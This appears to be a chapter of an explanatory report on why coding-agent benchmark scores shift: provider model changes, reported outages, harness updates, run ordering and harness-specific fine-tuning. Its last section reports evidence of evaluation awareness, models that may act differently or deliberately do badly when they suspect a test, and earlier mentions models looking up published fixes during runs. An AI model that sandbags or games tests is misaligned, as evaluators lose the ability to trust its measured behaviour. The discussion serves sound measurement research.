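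*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for such changes. Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some providers report the highest of these. The researchers sent the letter "x" to each endpoint once an hour, asked for a single token in reply and recorded the reported probabilities. The probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24. They reported a change only if the difference was far outside the endpoint's usual range.

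Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, the chance that an endpoint changes between two tests is about 3% if they are two weeks apart and 13% if they are two months apart. The real rate may be higher, because the researchers set a strict threshold for detecting a change. But they didn't measure the effect on benchmark scores, and some of the changes may have had none. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Nebius, one of the two that declined, added that it makes changes regularly.

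Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models. But those companies' endpoints also changed more often, about 1.1 times per year of monitoring, compared with 0.3 for those of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined, and OpenAI's had no changes. Open weights therefore protect a tester from drift only if the tester downloads them and runs them with the same software and settings every time.

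### Faults that providers have reported

Some changes are accidental. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another corrupted the output of several models for between four and nine days. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

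A fault that misroutes 16% of requests could affect many more than 16% of benchmark attempts, because an agent makes a new request at every step. If the provider chose a server for each request independently, 97% of attempts with 20 requests would include at least one misrouted request. If all the requests in an attempt went to the same server, 16% of attempts would be affected.

Testers can check whether a provider reported incidents on the dates of their runs, but the reports may be incomplete or vague at first. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models only on 12 September, over a week after some of the faults had ended. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) began as a notice of a "potential issue", which could mean slow responses, failed requests or worse answers.

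A drop in performance may have no single cause. In autumn 2025, users complained that OpenAI's coding agent Codex was getting worse, and the company had a team investigate. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small problems but no large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, so the team stopped using it. A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were also compacting the conversation, and performance fell with each compaction. Compaction involves the harness and how people use it, but users would have seen only that Codex was doing worse.

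### Changes to the harness

Harness developers release new versions much more often than most software companies do. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the releases of five open-source harnesses. OpenCode averaged 18 a week, Codex 12, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code 10 each, and OpenHands CLI 1.5. Over the same period, Microsoft's code editor VS Code averaged 0.8. Most of these harnesses install updates automatically or prompt users to install them, so two runs a week apart may use different software even if the tester changed nothing.

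To find out how much the updates matter, Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one model, which they ran on their own server so that it couldn't change. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. The average score was 30.5%, with no significant trend from the first release to the last (p = 0.23). But the number of tokens the model processed per task grew from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones.

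The releases' scores showed no trend, but they ranged from 23% to 39%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute these fluctuations to the harness because the two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of tasks, but this conclusion is too strong. If 12.3% of tasks flip between reruns, the average of two 50-task runs has an uncertainty of about 2.5 points, and the best of 35 identical releases would typically score about 10 points higher than the worst. The actual range was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but chance could explain most of the differences between one release and the next. For example, the rise from 26% to 33% between versions 0.2.3 and 0.3.0 is only 2 sigma.

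The study may also miss some real improvements. Harness developers adjust their software to suit new models, and a test with one fixed model can't detect improvements that help only other models. Still, the result fits Liu and Han's finding that a year-old version of Claude Code did about as well as the current one.

A single bad release can distort a comparison more than a slow trend can. Ben Sghaier and colleagues left out version 0.0.11 because a bug had severely restricted the model's tools. If a harness updated itself to a release like that halfway through a comparison, the tester might blame the model for the resulting drop in scores.

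Many users did blame the model when Claude Code got worse in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes in the company's products, including the harness:

| Change | In effect |
|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April |
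| An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls | 16 to 20 April |

The service that runs the models was unaffected. A tester who used the default settings on both 3 March and 5 March would have unknowingly compared two levels of reasoning effort. Testers can avoid this by setting the effort explicitly, as Liu and Han did where they could.

Ordinary testing can easily miss a harness error, as the other two changes show. Benchmark attempts usually run without a break, so they would rarely trigger a bug that requires an hour of idle time. The word limit passed several weeks of internal tests before its release. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

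Testers can prevent most of this by pinning the harness, which means installing a particular version, turning off updates and recording the version number. Even careful testers may find this hard to do consistently. Liu and Han used one version of mini-SWE-agent throughout, but their Claude Code runs used several releases, from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. Pinning also can't hold constant the parts of a product that run on the company's servers. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of a system on or off.

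### Interleaved runs

When testers can't freeze the model, they can order the runs to reduce the error that drift causes. Suppose harness B is really 2 points better than harness A, and the provider's changes raise every score by 1 point a week. If A scores 70% in week one, B will score 73% in week two. This 3-point gap consists of the real 2-point difference and 1 point of drift.

Running the harnesses in the order A, B, B, A over four weeks removes the drift from the comparison, because A's runs in weeks one and four have the same average date as B's runs in weeks two and three. This works for any steady drift, but not always for a sudden change. The table compares the steady drift with a single 4-point jump at different times, ignoring random error.

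| Change in the model | Week 1 (A) | Week 2 (B) | Week 3 (B) | Week 4 (A) | B's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 72 | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| 1 point a week | 70 | 73 | 74 | 73 | 2 |
| 4 points before week 2 | 70 | 76 | 76 | 74 | 4 |
| 4 points before week 3 | 70 | 72 | 76 | 74 | 2 |
| 4 points before week 4 | 70 | 72 | 72 | 74 | 0 |

The jump cancels only if it comes exactly in the middle. Otherwise half of it is added to or subtracted from the gap between A and B, which either doubles B's lead or hides it completely. In the simple A, B order, a jump between the two runs would add all 4 points to the gap.

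The two runs of A also provide a check, because their scores should match if nothing has changed. But given the usual variation between reruns, a 4-point jump between two single runs would be slightly under 2 sigma, so testers could easily overlook it.

Interleaving the tasks themselves is better. If testers run each task in both harnesses at about the same time, a sudden change in the model can fall between the two attempts at only a few tasks. In nearly all the other pairs of attempts, both harnesses use the model in the same state. The measured score gap between the harnesses is then an average of the gaps before and after the change, and testers can calculate each one separately if they know the date of the change.

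A change that affects the harnesses differently is another kind of interaction, and interleaving can't remove it. If 5% of requests went to a faulty server at random, about 40% of attempts with ten requests would include at least one request to that server, compared with 79% of attempts with thirty. A harness that makes more requests per attempt would therefore lose more points.

Replacing a model between runs can reverse the ranking of two harnesses. In Liu and Han's first runs on the hard45 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 22 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 19 in OpenCode. DeepSeek then replaced it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which passed 27 in OpenCode. Liu and Han treated the two as separate models. But if DeepSeek had kept the old name, a tester who ran mini-SWE-agent before the change and OpenCode after it would have seen OpenCode lead by five tasks, or 11 points, even though it trailed by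 three tasks with the old model.

### A fixed model for reference

Testers can also download an open-weight model, keep it on their own computers and run it as a reference alongside the hosted model, using the same harness each time. If the hosted model's score falls by 8 points and the reference model's score stays the same, the cause is probably on the provider's side. If both fall, the testers should check the harness, the containers and the grading software.

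Rerunning a reference model is more useful for detecting a change than for correcting scores. Subtracting the reference model's change in score from the hosted model's would combine the random errors of four runs. With the typical random error of 1.5 points per run, the result would have an uncertainty of 3 points. Nine runs of each model on each occasion would reduce this to 1 point. The reference model may also react differently from the hosted model to a change in the harness. For instance, a limit of 25 words between tool calls would hardly affect a model that already wrote very little.

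A fixed set of short prompts costs much less to repeat than a benchmark. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples a model's answers to such a set at intervals and tests whether the mix of answers has shifted. In controlled trials, the system detected changes to the model version, the software that runs the model and its numerical precision. Chauvin and colleagues' method costs even less, about 14 cents a year for hourly checks, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter report the probabilities it requires.

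Testers can use either method to decide which runs to compare, and can repeat the benchmark if the model changed partway through. Neither method measures how many points a change adds to or takes from the score. Tools that only identify which model is answering are less suitable, because they often average out the small variations that would reveal a change within one model.

### Models trained for one harness

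Developers often improve a model at programming by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on recordings of successful attempts. Most of the public recordings come from a single harness, OpenHands. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, examined what happens when models trained this way move to other harnesses. The table gives the SWE-bench Verified scores of one such model, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, and of the Qwen model from which its developers started:

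| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Gain in points | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

The fine-tuned model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The original model also scored 11 points lower there, so only about 18 of the 29 points seem to come from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the original in every harness, but its improvement was much smaller in some of them.

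Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between harnesses, since the scores of all four fine-tuned models had a wider overall range than those of the original models. But Qwen3-32B, one of the original models, still fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego, a fine-tuned version of it, fell less between the same two harnesses, from 52.6% to 37.6%. SWE-Lego's worst score was 8.4% in OpenCode, because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls.

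The OpenHands scores of the fine-tuned models also come from earlier reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues measured the other scores themselves. Different test conditions could therefore explain part of the gap, but not most of it for the Nebius model, whose scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by almost 26 points even though the same researchers measured both.

The researchers suspect that a model learns a way of planning from the harness it was trained in, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. Two of the models scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code and OpenCode when asked to write a plan first, which fits the explanation but is small enough to be chance. Training on recordings in a variety of formats didn't solve the problem. One model trained that way scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code, but 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

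These were fairly small open models, and a large commercial model may be more adaptable. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own harness, it passed 21 of the hard45 tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three harnesses. With so few tasks, though, an advantage of several points from using the developer's own harness could have gone unnoticed.

Freezing the weights doesn't remove this effect, because the training has already changed them. Interleaving doesn't remove it either, because the model would perform better with the same harness in every run. Testers who want to rank models can reduce the bias by including harnesses that none of the developers trained on, if the developers disclose which ones they used. They can also test the original model where it is available, as Thangarajah and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the training from the difficulty of the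 harness.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a neutron, a model can behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported models writing in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Researchers have also found that models can often tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. In some experiments, models behaved worse after researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, which is usually called evaluation awareness. Most of this evidence concerns safety tests, and it is less clear how much recognising a test changes a programming score.

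A model may also recognise a particular task without treating it as a test. The benchmark's tasks come from public projects, so the models that looked up published fixes in Liu and Han's early runs may have remembered some of the problem numbers from training.

A harness could affect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, because the harness supplies much of the text the model reads. A commercial harness with thousands of words of instructions may look like ordinary use, while a bare command line in a container may look like a benchmark. If a model worked harder, took fewer risks or deliberately did badly in one harness, its scores would differ even though its ability was the same. The harness comparisons discussed here have not measured this effect, so its size and direction are unknown.

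A model with pinned weights will still respond to clues that it is being tested. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, or they can change only the clues and see whether the score changes, as physicists vary one setting of an apparatus. Reading the model's reasoning can also help, although a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Comparing two harnesses is a poor way to look for this problem, because both scores will share the error if the harnesses reveal the test equally.
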